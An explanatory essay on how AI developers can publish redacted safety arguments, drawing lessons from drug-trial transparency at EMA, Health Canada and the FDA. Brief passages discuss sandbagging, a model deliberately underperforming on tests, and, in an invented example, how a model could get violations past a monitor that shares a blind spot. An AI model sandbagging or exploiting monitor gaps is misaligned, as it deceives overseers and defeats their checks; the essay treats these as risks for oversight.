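# Publishing frontier AI safety arguments without revealing sensitive details: lessons from drug trial transparency

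## What is an AI safety argument, and which parts of it are sensitive?

A handful of companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, train "frontier" AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Some of these models could help a person break into computer systems or build a weapon, and some work for long stretches inside the companies' own networks with little supervision. Developers therefore publish safety arguments, which are sets of claims, reasoning and evidence offered to show that a model's risk is acceptable. Before publication, they redact (black out) parts of these arguments, including text that would help an attacker or a competitor. Outsiders then have to decide how far to believe a conclusion without seeing all the reasoning and evidence behind it.

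Drug regulators have struggled with much the same problem for more than fifteen years. A company that wants to sell a medicine gives the regulator its evidence from trials on patients. Doctors and researchers wanted to check that evidence, but companies worried that publishing it could reveal trade secrets or let readers identify patients. Regulators and companies have since tried publishing redacted reports and giving approved researchers controlled access to patient records. Independent teams have re-analysed some of the data.

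### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. Engineers used safety cases long before AI developers needed them. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) trace their formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Aviation, rail and petrochemical firms also use them.

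Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. The scope specifies which system the case covers, how people will use it, and which later changes would void the argument. The objectives define "safe enough". In their example, a risk is unacceptable if the system has at least a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The developer then breaks each objective into sub-claims that would together imply it, and attaches evidence to each one. The developer bears the burden of proof, so a reviewer presumes the system unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise.

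People most easily leave out the reasoning that connects evidence to a claim. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of something, evidence as an artefact such as a test result, and an argument as the rule that connects the two. "The model failed 36 of 40 hard tasks" is evidence, but it gives no reason to think the model is safe until someone explains why those tasks represent the danger. Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, found a published AI template that places a claim about cyberattack risk directly above its evidence, with no argument connecting them.

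Buhl and colleagues describe several types of safety argument. A developer can argue inability (the model is not capable enough to do serious harm), control (safeguards would stop it), trustworthiness (it could do harm but reliably does not) or deference (other AI systems have verified that it will not). They expected early safety cases to rely on inability and later ones to move away from it as models improved. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the same shift for the risk of sabotage by a model, where the case may at first rely heavily on what the model cannot do, and later on monitoring, restrictions and evidence about the model's inclinations.

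This shift probably makes the secrecy problem worse over time. An inability argument consists largely of test scores, most of which a developer can publish without much harm. For a control argument, the developer has to describe its safeguards and how often they fail, which is information an attacker would want. The engineers' main criticism, made by Feakins and colleagues, is that AI safety cases concentrate on tests at release, whereas an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions its makers took throughout development. An AI developer that accepted this criticism would also have to document its choices about training data and methods, which companies guard closely.

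Developers publish safety arguments in several types of document. A system card comes out with a new model and describes its test results, uses and safeguards. It may imply an argument without stating it, so a reader can accept every result and still not know what the developer concludes from them. A safety case states the full argument for one system, usually before a particular decision such as a release. A risk report is a developer's periodic account of its safety argument for one or more models. Anthropic commits to publishing one every three to six months, covering all its publicly available models and some that only its staff use, with an assessment of the overall risk and whether the benefits justify it.

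### Three kinds of sensitive content

Anthropic's policy lists legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy as grounds for redacting a risk report. "Public safety" covers two kinds of information that are better considered separately, because leaking each would hurt different people.

Hazardous information is detail that could help someone cause harm. For example, if a developer tests whether its model can help make a weapon, the test questions concentrate on the difficult steps, and graded answers would tell a reader how to get past them. A leak could harm members of the public who may never have used the model, and nobody could recall the information or patch the problem afterwards. The need for secrecy therefore has no natural end date, and the developer should not waive it, because other people would bear the harm.

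Security details about safeguards are a related kind of sensitive information. They describe how the filters and monitors around a model work and, above all, what they miss. A leak hurts whoever depends on the safeguard, starting with the developer and its customers. But the developer can often fix a weakness, which removes much of the reason for secrecy. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that companies rarely publish the results of penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break into a system. The paper's own indicators of insider threat are meant mainly for confidential submission to regulators.

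This justification is easy to apply too broadly. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) separate safeguards, which catch violations, from alignment practices, which shape how a model behaves. Describing how a model is trained to decline harmful requests will generally not reveal a specific weakness. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI companies on how much they disclose, acknowledges that openness about security involves trade-offs but argues that companies could meet its standard with little or no loss of security.

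Commercially sensitive facts include training methods, the make-up of training data, and compute, which is the amount of calculation that went into a model. Drug regulators use the term "commercially confidential information" for non-public information whose disclosure could harm its owner's legitimate economic interests. Charnock and colleagues note that compute figures could expose a developer's research strategy, and that details of a model's family could alert competitors to a new training run well before release. Secrecy here protects the company's private interest, which is real but has the weakest claim of the three against readers who bear the risk. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) accepts that companies have legitimate reasons to say little about training data, but adds that their silence makes it harder for researchers and auditors to judge how the data affect safety.

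Sensitive details cannot always be sorted neatly by who would be harmed if they were disclosed. Charnock and colleagues worry that if one company disclosed a large shift of compute towards its own AI research, its competitors might feel they had to speed up as well. The public would then also have a stake in a commercial secret. They also list damage to reputation among the risks of disclosure. Anthropic's stated grounds for redaction do not include embarrassment, and it should not be one, but a company can redact something embarrassing and cite another ground. For example, a bad result from a safeguard test would both help attackers and embarrass the company, and an outsider who sees only the redaction cannot tell which worried the developer more.

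### Four levels of scrutiny

How much a redaction hinders readers depends on what they want to do with the document, and drug regulation has useful terms for describing this. To get a marketing authorisation, which is a regulator's permission to sell a medicine, a company submits a clinical study report on each trial. This is a long technical document that sets out the trial's design, statistical methods and results. The company's statisticians compute the report's summary tables from the individual participant data, which are the trial records of each patient.

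The least demanding way to scrutinize a safety argument is to read it and ask whether the sub-claims, if true, would establish the top claim. This requires only the text of the claims and the reasoning, and it can reveal gaps in the logic but not bad tests.

To check the method used to evaluate an AI model, a reader also needs the prompts, the scoring rules and the scaffolding, which is the software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps. Maheshwari and colleagues want developers to put all of these in a technical annex, which would serve the same purpose as the clinical study report in medicine. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) complain in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information about AI models seldom gives the precise conditions of an evaluation or lets a reader tell whether someone softened or withheld bad findings.

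Re-analysis means recomputing the answer from the raw results, perhaps with different assumptions about which results to exclude. It requires individual participant data for a drug, and the score or full log of each attempt for an AI model.

Finally, someone can repeat the test and collect new data. This is the only level that does not depend on the developer keeping honest records. Repeating a drug trial requires new patients and often takes years, while repeating a test on an AI model can take days if the developer provides access to the model and the tasks. This makes AI easier to check than medicine, except when the test questions are themselves hazardous. Buhl and colleagues suggest that reviewers reproduce a selection of a developer's capability tests.

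### An invented example

This example and its numbers are invented. A developer argues that its new model cannot work unattended for long, and so could not carry out a lengthy act of sabotage inside the company. The developer offers three pieces of evidence.

| Evidence | Invented result | Purpose in the argument | Reason to redact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on 200 computer tasks, grouped by how long a skilled person needs | 91 of 100 tasks under one hour; 33 of 60 tasks of one to eight hours; 4 of 40 longer tasks | The model fails at long work | Later models could train on the tasks, which would spoil the test |
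| Compute comparison with an older model that outsiders have tested thoroughly | 1.5 times the older model's training compute | A large hidden jump in ability is unlikely | Competitors |
| Detection rate of a monitor, a second AI system that watches the first | Flagged 95 of 100 staged violations | Staff would notice if the model carried on anyway | Attackers |

The compute comparison has a real counterpart. When METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, assessed the risks of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it relied partly on OpenAI's assertion that the measured capabilities fitted the trend in effective training compute.

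Redacting the task scores first would reduce the result to "performance on long tasks was poor". Readers could no longer tell whether "poor" means 10% or 40%, or how precise the figure is. (With 4 successes in 40, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 24%.) Even the totals in the table don't show whether repeated attempts would help the model. If each attempt at a long task has an independent 10% chance of success, a model allowed ten attempts has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of succeeding at least once, which is not reassuring. If the model always solves the same four tasks and never the other 36, extra attempts make no difference. Both cases are consistent with "4 of 40". Distinguishing them requires the results of repeated attempts on each task, so a developer that publishes only totals lets people read its argument but not re-analyse its data.

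The developer might also publish every score but hide the tasks, so readers could redo the arithmetic without knowing whether the tasks resemble unattended work. METR (2026) raises a similar doubt about its own measurements, because all the tasks in one of its test suites are self-contained, while most months-long tasks that people do require collaboration.

If the developer publishes the scores but redacts the compute figure, the reader loses a check on whether the low scores are believable. Testers may have prompted the model badly, or the model may have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A careful reader would be suspicious if the new model had used fifteen times the older one's compute and scored barely better, but the same scores would look ordinary at 1.5 times. The developer could publish "less than twice" instead of the exact figure, along the lines of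 the coarse or normalised summaries that Charnock and colleagues propose. That would tell a safety researcher nearly as much as the exact figure, while telling a competitor rather little.

The evidence about the monitor is harder to publish safely. At a 95% detection rate, and assuming that attempts are independent, a model that tries twenty violations has about a 64% chance of getting at least one past the monitor (1 − 0.95²⁰). At 99%, the chance falls to about 18%. Readers need the rate to tell these situations apart, and the developer could probably publish it safely. The difficulty is with the five violations that the monitor missed. The 95% average is fair if they have nothing in common, but close to meaningless if all five used the same trick, because anyone who knows the trick gets through every time. A rounded figure would not show which is the case, so the developer would have to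 publish the trick to settle the question in public.

These redactions differ in materiality, meaning whether the redacted passage matters to the conclusion the developer asks readers to accept. Anthropic's policy applies this idea by classing a report as "significantly redacted" when the redactions remove information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would think important for judging the overall risk, to the point where someone with only the public version could not properly decide whether to agree.

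By that standard, the scores on long tasks are clearly material in the invented case, but the monitor's misses may not be. Because the model completed only 4 of the 40 long tasks, a reader could ignore the monitor and still find the conclusion plausible. If the model had completed 30, the whole conclusion would depend on the monitor, and its misses would be material. Materiality therefore depends on a passage's role in the argument, not on its length or the danger of publishing it. A developer that wants outsiders to judge its redactions has to show its claims and how each piece of evidence supports them, even where it hides the evidence itself. People who have read the hidden text can help outsiders judge the rest. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that outside evaluators explain in their public reports whether any redactions affect their conclusions.

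## How did drug regulators come to publish trial evidence?

In 2007, companies that wanted to sell a new medicine across the European Union sent their clinical study reports to the European Medicines Agency (EMA), but outsiders could not see them. EMA published its assessment of each medicine it approved, but not the underlying evidence. Doctors and researchers who wanted more detail had to rely on articles in medical journals.

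Journal articles can mislead even when every sentence in them is true. A company may never publish a trial that went badly, so anyone who averages the published trials gets too favourable an answer. Authors can also choose which results of a trial to report. Suppose a drug does nothing, and researchers test ten independent outcomes at the usual 5% level. The chance that at least one of them looks like a real difference is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). If the article reports only that one, readers cannot tell that the other nine showed nothing. To find out, they would need the protocol (the plan researchers write before a trial starts) and the clinical study report, which gives the results for every outcome.

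### A request about two diet drugs

On 29 June 2007, researchers at the Nordic Cochrane Centre, a Danish healthcare research centre, asked EMA for the study reports and protocols from trials of two weight-loss drugs, orlistat and rimonabant. They argued that biased reporting of drug trials was common and that independent researchers should reanalyse the trials. EMA refused in August and again in September because it thought disclosure would undermine the companies' commercial interests. In October the researchers complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

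As the case went on, EMA also said that competitors could use the reports to start developing similar drugs or to work out a company's long-term plans. The reports contained personal data too, and EMA thought that removing it would take too much work, since the files on one drug ran to about 500 volumes of 300 to 400 pages each. It offered its own assessment reports instead, but the researchers replied that these lacked important details of the trials' methods. EMA also insisted that evaluating medicines was its own task and "not a shared responsibility with the general public".

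According to the EMA, the researchers had to prove that the public interest in disclosure outweighed the companies' interests. The researchers admitted that they could not show the reports would save lives, because they had not seen the reports. They could only point to other drugs, for which they had documented biased publications.

In October 2009, the Ombudsman sent staff to inspect the files. The seven orlistat studies filled 33 volumes, far fewer than the hundreds that EMA had cited. The documents contained nothing about the drugs' composition or manufacture, or about the companies' marketing and development strategies, and they identified patients only by number. Meanwhile, the Danish medicines regulator had given the same researchers 14,309 pages on another weight-loss drug, including 56 study reports, about a year after they asked.

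On 19 May 2010 the Ombudsman found that EMA's refusal was maladministration and recommended that it release the documents or explain convincingly why it could not. On 31 August EMA agreed to release them, and the Ombudsman closed the case on 24 November. This was too late to warn European patients about one of the two drugs, rimonabant. EMA had recommended suspending it in 2008, and its manufacturer then gave up the authorisation. EMA fairly cited the suspension as evidence that its supervision worked, but outsiders had no chance to check the trials while people were taking the drug.

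For three years the two sides had disagreed about what the documents contained, but only EMA could read them. AI developers' redactions create the same difficulty. In the diet-drug case, someone independent of both sides had the power to inspect the files, and the inspection did not bear out EMA's claims.

In 2008, EMA told the Ombudsman that its rules gave it no basis for signing a confidentiality agreement or for treating applicants differently according to their motives. The Ombudsman thought a compromise was still possible, and in January 2009 suggested that EMA show the reports privately to these researchers for their study. EMA refused. When it later opened its files, companies' competitors also gained access.

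### Release on request, and two lawsuits

EMA's Management Board adopted a general policy on access to documents, Policy 0043, on 1 December 2010. The European Ombudsman welcomed it as a wider application of recommendations from two recent cases, one of them the diet-drug complaint. Under this policy, EMA releases documents on request. The revised version, *European Medicines Agency policy on access to documents* (2018), explains that EMA first consults the company that wrote the document and removes confidential passages and personal data, but makes the final decision itself. It generally releases nothing until the procedure on the medicine has ended, to protect its deliberations from outside pressure.

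By April 2013, EMA had released over 1.9 million pages under the policy, according to EMA's *European Medicines Agency receives interim decisions of the General Court* (2013). Reports that the agency released on request helped researchers re-analyse the trials of the influenza drug Tamiflu.

The first legal challenges came in 2013. On 14 January EMA decided to give a third party some documents from an application to use Humira, a medicine made by AbbVie, for Crohn's disease. AbbVie sued on 29 January, according to a later order by the General Court (2013), the EU court that heard the case. A second company, InterMune, sued over its medicine Esbriet. On 25 April the court's president ordered EMA to withhold InterMune's documents until the court had ruled, and AbbVie won a similar order. Arnold & Porter's *Interim relief granted in challenge to EMA's decision* (2013) describes whoever requested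 InterMune's documents as a competitor, so the company's worry about releasing them was plausible.

EMA doubted that its releases had done any damage. When five industry associations asked to join the case on AbbVie's side, EMA objected that three of them had not shown any effect on investment, even though it had already disclosed almost two million pages. It added that some members of those associations had asked it for similar documents. The General Court admitted all five because a possible financial effect was enough to join the case. It also admitted the British Medical Association on EMA's side. Five governments, the Ombudsman and a European consumers' organisation were already supporting EMA.

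The case never reached a judgment. EMA appealed against the interim orders and got them annulled, but still did not release the documents, as BioCentury's *Suits challenging EMA's transparency policy ongoing* reported. AbbVie then proposed a new set of redactions, EMA accepted them, and the company withdrew its suit in April 2014. EMA called the redactions "very limited" and said they did not much affect the reports' readability. Murray (2014), in *Abbvie withdraw case against European Medicines Agency*, was not sure this was good news, because nobody could judge that without seeing the redacted parts. The European Ombudsman (2014) may have had similar concerns, and wrote to EMA about the new redactions on 16 April as part of an inquiry it had opened on its own initiative. InterMune dropped its case too, as Pharmafile reported. The EU courts did not rule on whether study reports are confidential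 until later, in suits by other companies.

### Publication without a request

Releasing evidence on request works only if somebody knows what to ask for, and each request makes work for the agency. In 2012, EMA started planning to publish trial evidence without waiting for requests. Its Management Board unanimously adopted the plan, Policy 0070, on 2 October 2014. According to EMA's *Publication of clinical reports* (2014), the policy applied to new applications submitted from 1 January 2015, and to applications for new uses or new versions of existing medicines submitted from 1 July 2015. EMA published the first reports online on 20 October 2016.

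Under the policy, EMA publishes a company's full study reports and its overview and summary of the clinical evidence, whether or not it approved the medicine. Each report comes with three appendices: the protocol, a sample of the form for recording a patient's data, and the statistical methods. The revised policy, *European Medicines Agency policy on publication of clinical data for medicinal products* (2019), changed little except the governing law. In it, EMA says that access will let third parties verify the original analysis and challenge the regulator's positions. EMA had told the Ombudsman nearly the opposite in 2009.

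The terms of use deal with the problem of competitors by restricting what readers may do with the reports. Anyone who registers can read them on screen, and people who prove their identity can download them for academic or other non-commercial research. Readers may not use them to support an application to sell a medicine anywhere in the world, and may not try to identify patients. EMA accepts no responsibility for whether readers obey the terms, but the companies can enforce them. The terms probably deter a rival from openly submitting another company's report to a regulator, but would do much less to stop the rival's scientists from learning from it.

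In the first year, EMA published 54 dossiers on 50 medicines, according to EMA's *Clinical data publication*. Then Britain's decision to leave the EU forced the agency to move from London to Amsterdam, and it cut back on less urgent work. EMA's *Brexit preparedness* (2018) announced that it would start no new publication procedures from 1 August 2018 and would finish only the packages it had received by the end of July. (Fernández López (2024), in *Legacy procedures*, an EMA presentation, puts the suspension in December 2018, which may be when the agency finished those packages.)

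In 2020, EMA made an exception to the suspension for COVID-19 vaccines and treatments. Companies kept sending it new data on these products through many kinds of procedure, and it published data from all of them, including interim results and data on boosters. *Transparency on Clinical Data* (Quigley, 2023) counts 46 procedures published in 2022, not far below the 54 dossiers of the first year, when the policy covered medicines for every disease. EMA seems to have been able to publish at a reasonable pace during the suspension when it made this a priority.

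For other medicines, the interruption lasted about five years. Researchers in the EU could still request documents under Policy 0043, but by October 2018 EMA had stopped processing requests from outside the EU because it had too many. Researchers elsewhere then had no direct way to get study reports from those years from EMA. In November 2024 the agency proposed a way to deal with these older files.

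EMA restarted publication for medicines with new active substances, starting with applications on which its scientific committee gave an opinion from September 2023 onwards. It set itself a deadline of 120 days after the opinion. EMA's *Clinical Data Publication (CDP)* (2 July 2025) describes a wider scope for opinions since May 2025, covering all new applications and major new uses of existing medicines. This scope excludes generics and biosimilars (close copies of chemical and biological medicines), although both were among the medicines in the first year's releases. Quigley's *Clinical data publication* (2024) had listed negative opinions and withdrawn applications in the plan for this stage.

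EMA has not carried out the second half of Policy 0070, the release of individual participant data. In 2014 it said it planned to do this after consulting patients, doctors, academics and companies about privacy. Parexel, a firm that runs trials for drug companies, wrote during the suspension that this consultation had not begun. The July 2025 guidance still refers companies to the 2019 text, which describes the release of patient data as a future phase and gives no date. Readers of EMA's website can therefore check how a company ran its trial and what its tables show, but they cannot recompute the tables from the patients' records.

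### Canada and the United States

Canada made the release of trial evidence part of its drug regulations, while EMA publishes it under the agency's own policy, which it could suspend itself. Canada Gazette's *Regulations Amending the Food and Drug Regulations (Public Release of Clinical Information)* (2019) gives the registration date of the change as 4 March 2019. Guidance from Health Canada, the national regulator, followed on 12 March. *Public Release of Clinical Information* (2019) describes both proactive publication and release on request.

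Health Canada publishes the evidence after its final decision on an application. According to Mondaq's *Health Canada publishes new amendments to the Food and Drug Regulations*, this includes cases where a company withdraws after the regulator has found its application deficient. Unlike Policy 0070, the scheme also lets people request evidence from applications decided before the rules changed. It covers medical devices as well as drugs. *Optimizing the Data Available Via Health Canada's Clinical Information Portal* counts more than 160 released submissions by the third year of a four-year phase-in. Torys' *Public access to clinical information on drugs and medical devices granted* (2019) notes that Health Canada will not publish individual patient records, which EMA does not publish either. The two regulators now share a template in which companies explain how they have anonymised their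 reports, which saves companies some duplicate work.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has mostly published its own reasoning instead of the companies' study reports. When it approves a drug, it posts its staff's reviews and related documents online. In 2018, it began a small pilot to publish study reports, but it did not make this a general practice.

In 2025 the FDA began to publish its complete response letters in bulk. It sends these letters to companies to explain why it will not approve an application in its present form. On 10 July it published the first batch, of more than 200 letters, and presented it as a significant step in transparency. Wicks and Butler (2025), in *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy*, were less impressed. All of these letters concerned products that the FDA later approved, and most were already on its website among the approval documents.

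The second batch, released on 4 September, was a bigger change. It contained 89 letters about pending or withdrawn applications, which the FDA had never made public before (Wicks and Butler, *Radical Transparency, Act II*, 2025). The FDA also promised to release new letters promptly. One lawyer worried that this might break the agency's own disclosure rules (RAPS, *FDA to publish CRLs promptly as drugs are rejected*, 2025).

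| Regulator | What it publishes | When | Rejected applications? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMA, Policy 0043 | Documents it holds, if someone in the EU requests them | Since December 2010, once the procedure has ended | Yes |
| EMA, Policy 0070 | Study reports, overviews and summaries | Since October 2016, with a gap from 2018 to 2023 except for COVID-19 products | Yes, and withdrawn ones |
| Health Canada | Clinical evidence on drugs and devices | Since March 2019, after the final decision | Yes, and withdrawn ones |
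| FDA, reviews | Its staff's reviews and related documents | After approval | No |
| FDA, letters | Its reasons for not approving an application | In bulk since July 2025 | Yes, since September 2025 |

A reader can learn from a rejection letter what the regulator objected to, but has to trust the regulator's account of the trials. A study report lets the reader look for problems the regulator missed, though this may mean working through thousands of pages without knowing where to start. In Europe, EMA publishes both its assessment of a new medicine and the company's study reports, so a reader can use the assessment as a guide to the reports.

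## What may be redacted from a published trial report, and who decides?

Before EMA publishes a clinical study report, the company that wrote it proposes what to black out. EMA accepts or rejects each commercial redaction, and a company that disagrees can go to court. For patient privacy, however, the company chooses how to hide patients' identities, and EMA comments on the method without formally approving it. In the first year of publication, privacy redactions probably removed far more text than commercial ones.

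### What counts as commercially confidential

Under Policy 0070, information is commercially confidential if it is not publicly available and its disclosure "may undermine the legitimate economic interest" of the company. EMA's *Clinical Data Publication (CDP) Questions and Answers (Q&As)* (2023) explains that unpublished information does not qualify unless the company also shows how its release may hurt the company's economic interest or competitive position.

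When it applies this definition, EMA considers the type of product, the competition in its market, whether other regulators have approved it and how novel the trials were. The same sentence may therefore be confidential for one drug but not for another. Its status can also change over time. According to EMA's *Clinical Data Publication (CDP) Questions and Answers (Q&As)* (2025), the agency reassesses commercial redactions when a company submits an already published report with a later application.

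An annex to the policy lists information that might be confidential, such as details of laboratory tests that the company developed itself. EMA's *External guidance on the implementation of the European Medicines Agency policy* (2018) warns companies not to treat this list as permission to redact, and adds that most clinical information in the reports should not count as confidential.

### From proposal to publication

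The procedure overlaps with the end of EMA's scientific assessment of the medicine.

1. On day 121 of the assessment, EMA invites the company to take part and sends a list of the documents it expects to publish.
2. The company submits its proposed redactions no later than 30 days after EMA's scientific committee gives its opinion. It highlights each passage but leaves the words legible, so EMA's staff can read what it wants to hide.
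3. For every document with commercial redactions, the company fills in a justification table.
4. EMA accepts, partly accepts or rejects each proposal, and tells the company by day 47 after the submission.
5. The company agrees or disagrees by day 54 and sends a final version by day 74. EMA puts a watermark on every page and publishes the report by day 84.

Each row of the justification table covers one piece of information. The company enters the page, the section, the exact words it wants to hide and its reason. EMA fills in the last two columns with its decision and an explanation. The company also ticks a box to confirm that it has searched public sources for the information. If it highlights a passage but doesn't explain it in the table, EMA treats the proposal as invalid. EMA's *Summary of changes to the 'External guidance'* (2025) shows that, until 2025, the company also had to name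 the passage's category in the policy's annex, in a column EMA has since dropped.

If the company and EMA still disagree, the company can ask the EU courts to suspend EMA's decision. In the meantime, EMA publishes a version with the disputed passages blacked out, and replaces it once the court has decided on the suspension. If a company fails to deliver a final version, EMA posts a notice of non-compliance on its website. EMA reported full compliance in the first year.

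Readers of the published report can tell which redactions are commercial, because companies must label and colour them differently from privacy redactions. But EMA does not publish the completed tables containing the companies' justifications. This seems a missed opportunity. Some justifications would reveal confidential information, such as the name of an unannounced product, but EMA could publish many of the others with the redacted words removed.

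### What EMA refuses to hide

EMA uses five standard reasons for rejecting a redaction. The counts below, from EMA's *Clinical data publication (Policy 0070) report Oct 2016-Oct 2017* (2018), add up to more than the number of rejected redactions because EMA sometimes gave several reasons for one rejection.

| Reason for rejection | What it means | Times used in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Public domain | Anyone can already find the information | 172 |
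| Common knowledge | It follows from textbooks, guidelines or standard practice | 61 |
| Public interest | Readers need it to understand the trial or the decision | 57 |
| Insufficient justification | The company has not shown how release would hurt it | 216 |
| Irrelevant justification | The stated reason does not fit the hidden text | 50 |

The first reason applies to companies that have not checked what they or others have already published. EMA expects them to check their own websites, trial registers, other regulators' websites and the scientific literature. EMA gave this reason 172 times, which suggests that many companies did not search thoroughly.

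The public-interest reason covers information that readers need to judge how the company ran its studies, whether the data are reliable, how safe and effective the drug is, and how the company and EMA reached their conclusions. EMA's many examples of information it will not hide include the outcomes a trial measured, changes to the protocol, the statistical methods (including how the company filled in missing data) and the findings of audits and inspections. EMA also will not hide side effects, even those seen when doctors used the drug for a purpose EMA had not approved.

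This is in effect a materiality test, and it is stricter than Anthropic's. Under Anthropic's policy, a risk report with material redactions carries a label, whereas EMA does not allow companies to make material redactions on commercial grounds.

In 2018 EMA discouraged companies from blacking out entire pages, sub-sections or tables when only some of the sentences or figures were confidential. By 2023 it would not accept redaction "in bulk" without a proper justification. Redacting a whole page would hide many sentences that fail the definition along with the few that meet it, and nobody could match a reason to each one. Under the guidance, if a dose of 2.5 mL/kg is confidential, the company may hide the number but has to leave the unit, so the report reads "xx mL/kg".

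### Two justifications

In one justification that EMA considers insufficient, a company argues that its analytical methods are its intellectual property and that it spent significant time and money developing them. This may well be true, but the effort spent on a method isn't evidence that publishing it would cause harm. The company hasn't said which part of which method is new, or what a competitor could do with it. EMA does allow some redactions of analytical methods, and accepted 24 redactions of detailed information about them in the first year.

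EMA also rejects the justification that readers could take the information out of context and get a misleading picture of the drug's safety. It does so because this argument does not show how the company would lose a legitimate commercial advantage. An AI developer with an awkward test result might be tempted to argue the same.

The annex to Policy 0070 describes a redaction that EMA might accept. In some trials of a new anti-inflammatory medicine, the company also measured fats in the patients' blood. It did this to plan future studies, and did not use the measurements to support its application. A competitor who read about them could guess that the company was exploring a new use for the drug.

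To turn this into a valid entry in the table, the company would quote the exact words, describe the programme it has under way, and explain how a reader could infer the planned new use from the blood measurements. Saying only that it has not yet applied for that use would not satisfy EMA, since companies often announce such plans on their websites or in trial registers.

EMA might reject even a careful entry. The 2018 guidance lists exploratory outcomes, such as these blood measurements, among the things EMA does not consider confidential, which is hard to reconcile with the annex. But EMA accepted 18 redactions about future development plans in the first year, so justifications of this kind sometimes succeed.

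### How much the companies hid

In the first year, EMA published 3,279 documents with 1,308,244 pages. Companies proposed 454 commercial redactions across 28 of the 54 dossiers, counting information repeated within a document only once. EMA accepted 109 (24%) and rejected 345. The accepted redactions affected 134 pages, or about 0.01% of the total.

The share of pages is weak evidence for the scheme, because most pages of a study report contain nothing a company would want to hide, and one missing number can matter more than a hundred missing pages. The subjects of the accepted redactions are better evidence. The largest group, 39 of the 109, concerned the exact amounts of the product's ingredients. Others covered analytical methods, future plans, and contracts with suppliers. Little of this information would help a reader decide whether the drug works.

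These figures also exclude anything that companies never wrote down. In Citeline's *Protecting CCI And Partnership Submissions For EMA's Clinical Data Publication Policy*, a senior official at the drug company Janssen advises that the safest way to keep a secret out of EMA's publications is to leave it out of the report.

### Industry's objections

EFPIA, the drug companies' European federation, set out its objections before publication began, in its *Submission of comments on "External guidance on the procedural aspects"* (2015). EMA wanted companies to explain clearly how disclosure would hurt them. EFPIA's most serious objection was that a company can only demonstrate this harm once it has happened, when going to court no longer helps. It asked EMA to protect the information in doubtful cases as a precaution.

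Competitors do read these reports. When EMA surveyed users of its website in 2017, 62% of the 131 respondents worked in or for the pharmaceutical industry, and some said they used the reports to keep track of competitors. The survey doesn't show that any company lost money as a result.

EMA continued to require a specific explanation for each redaction instead of adopting the precautionary approach, which would have protected information whenever harm was conceivable. Insufficient justification was its most common reason for rejecting a proposed redaction. The precautionary approach would have allowed most of the redactions rejected for that reason, because a company can nearly always imagine a competitor benefiting from disclosure.

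EFPIA also complained that each application would require two extra submissions, often from the same staff who were busy getting the medicine approved. EFPIA suggested that EMA publish the reports with the companies' own commercial redactions, and review these only if someone requested the document. Based on the first year's figures, the published reports would then have contained about four times as many commercial redactions (454 instead of 109). The number might have been even higher, since companies would have known that EMA would not routinely check them.

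EMA kept its review but offered companies individual support with their first submission. In the first year, 33 companies accepted and six declined. Those that accepted were twice as likely to pass EMA's initial check of the package. Companies can now also send EMA draft justifications to find out which ones are likely to fail. In a pilot with Health Canada, one agency reviews a set of documents and both publish it.

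### What the courts require

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, ruled on the question of proof in two cases on 22 January 2020. Both concerned documents that EMA had decided to release on request under the EU's general law on access to documents. PTC Therapeutics had sued over a study report on Translarna, its medicine for the muscle-wasting disease Duchenne muscular dystrophy. MSD Animal Health had sued over toxicology reports on Bravecto, a flea and tick treatment for dogs. EMA had agreed to black out some passages, but the companies wanted it to withhold the documents entirely.

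The companies argued that EMA should presume such reports to be confidential as a whole. Advocate General Gerard Hogan, one of the court's own legal advisers, had agreed with them in 2019, but the court did not. It held that an EU institution may sometimes rely on a general presumption of confidentiality but never has to. Since EMA had instead examined these documents individually, the court didn't have to decide whether a presumption could ever apply to study reports. Its rulings therefore protect an agency that wants to publish, but are less clear about what they require of one that doesn't.

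The court also confirmed that a company must explain how releasing the particular information would specifically and actually undermine its commercial interests, and that the risk must be reasonably foreseeable and not purely hypothetical. This partly answers EFPIA's objection, because a company doesn't have to wait for the damage to occur.

### Canada and the United States

Canada's 2019 regulations largely avoid this argument about harm. Once Health Canada has made its final decision on a drug, the clinical information in the application stops being confidential business information, with two exceptions. The company can still protect information that it did not use to support the drug's proposed use, and descriptions of tests or methods that only it uses. These exceptions are similar to the future plans and analytical methods that EMA often agrees to redact, but a Canadian company must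 show that a passage fits one of them, however large a loss it expects from publication.

US law has moved in the companies' favour. The Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information. For decades, courts generally asked whether disclosure was likely to cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court dropped the requirement to prove such harm in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a case about a South Dakota newspaper's request for data on how much money individual shops received from food stamps. The Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy.

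By that definition, a company could probably protect much of a study report if it had always kept the report private. But a separate amendment from 2016 forbids agencies to withhold information unless they reasonably foresee harm to an interest that the law protects. The newspaper had made its request before the amendment took effect, so the Supreme Court did not apply it. Lower courts have since disagreed about whether the loss of secrecy is itself enough harm.

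### Secrecy that expires

In a blinded trial, patients and usually their doctors do not know who is getting which treatment, so their expectations cannot affect the results. A company may apply for approval with interim results while the trial is still running. If EMA published these results, participants might find out which treatment was doing better, and some might leave the trial or change their behaviour, which would make the later results less reliable.

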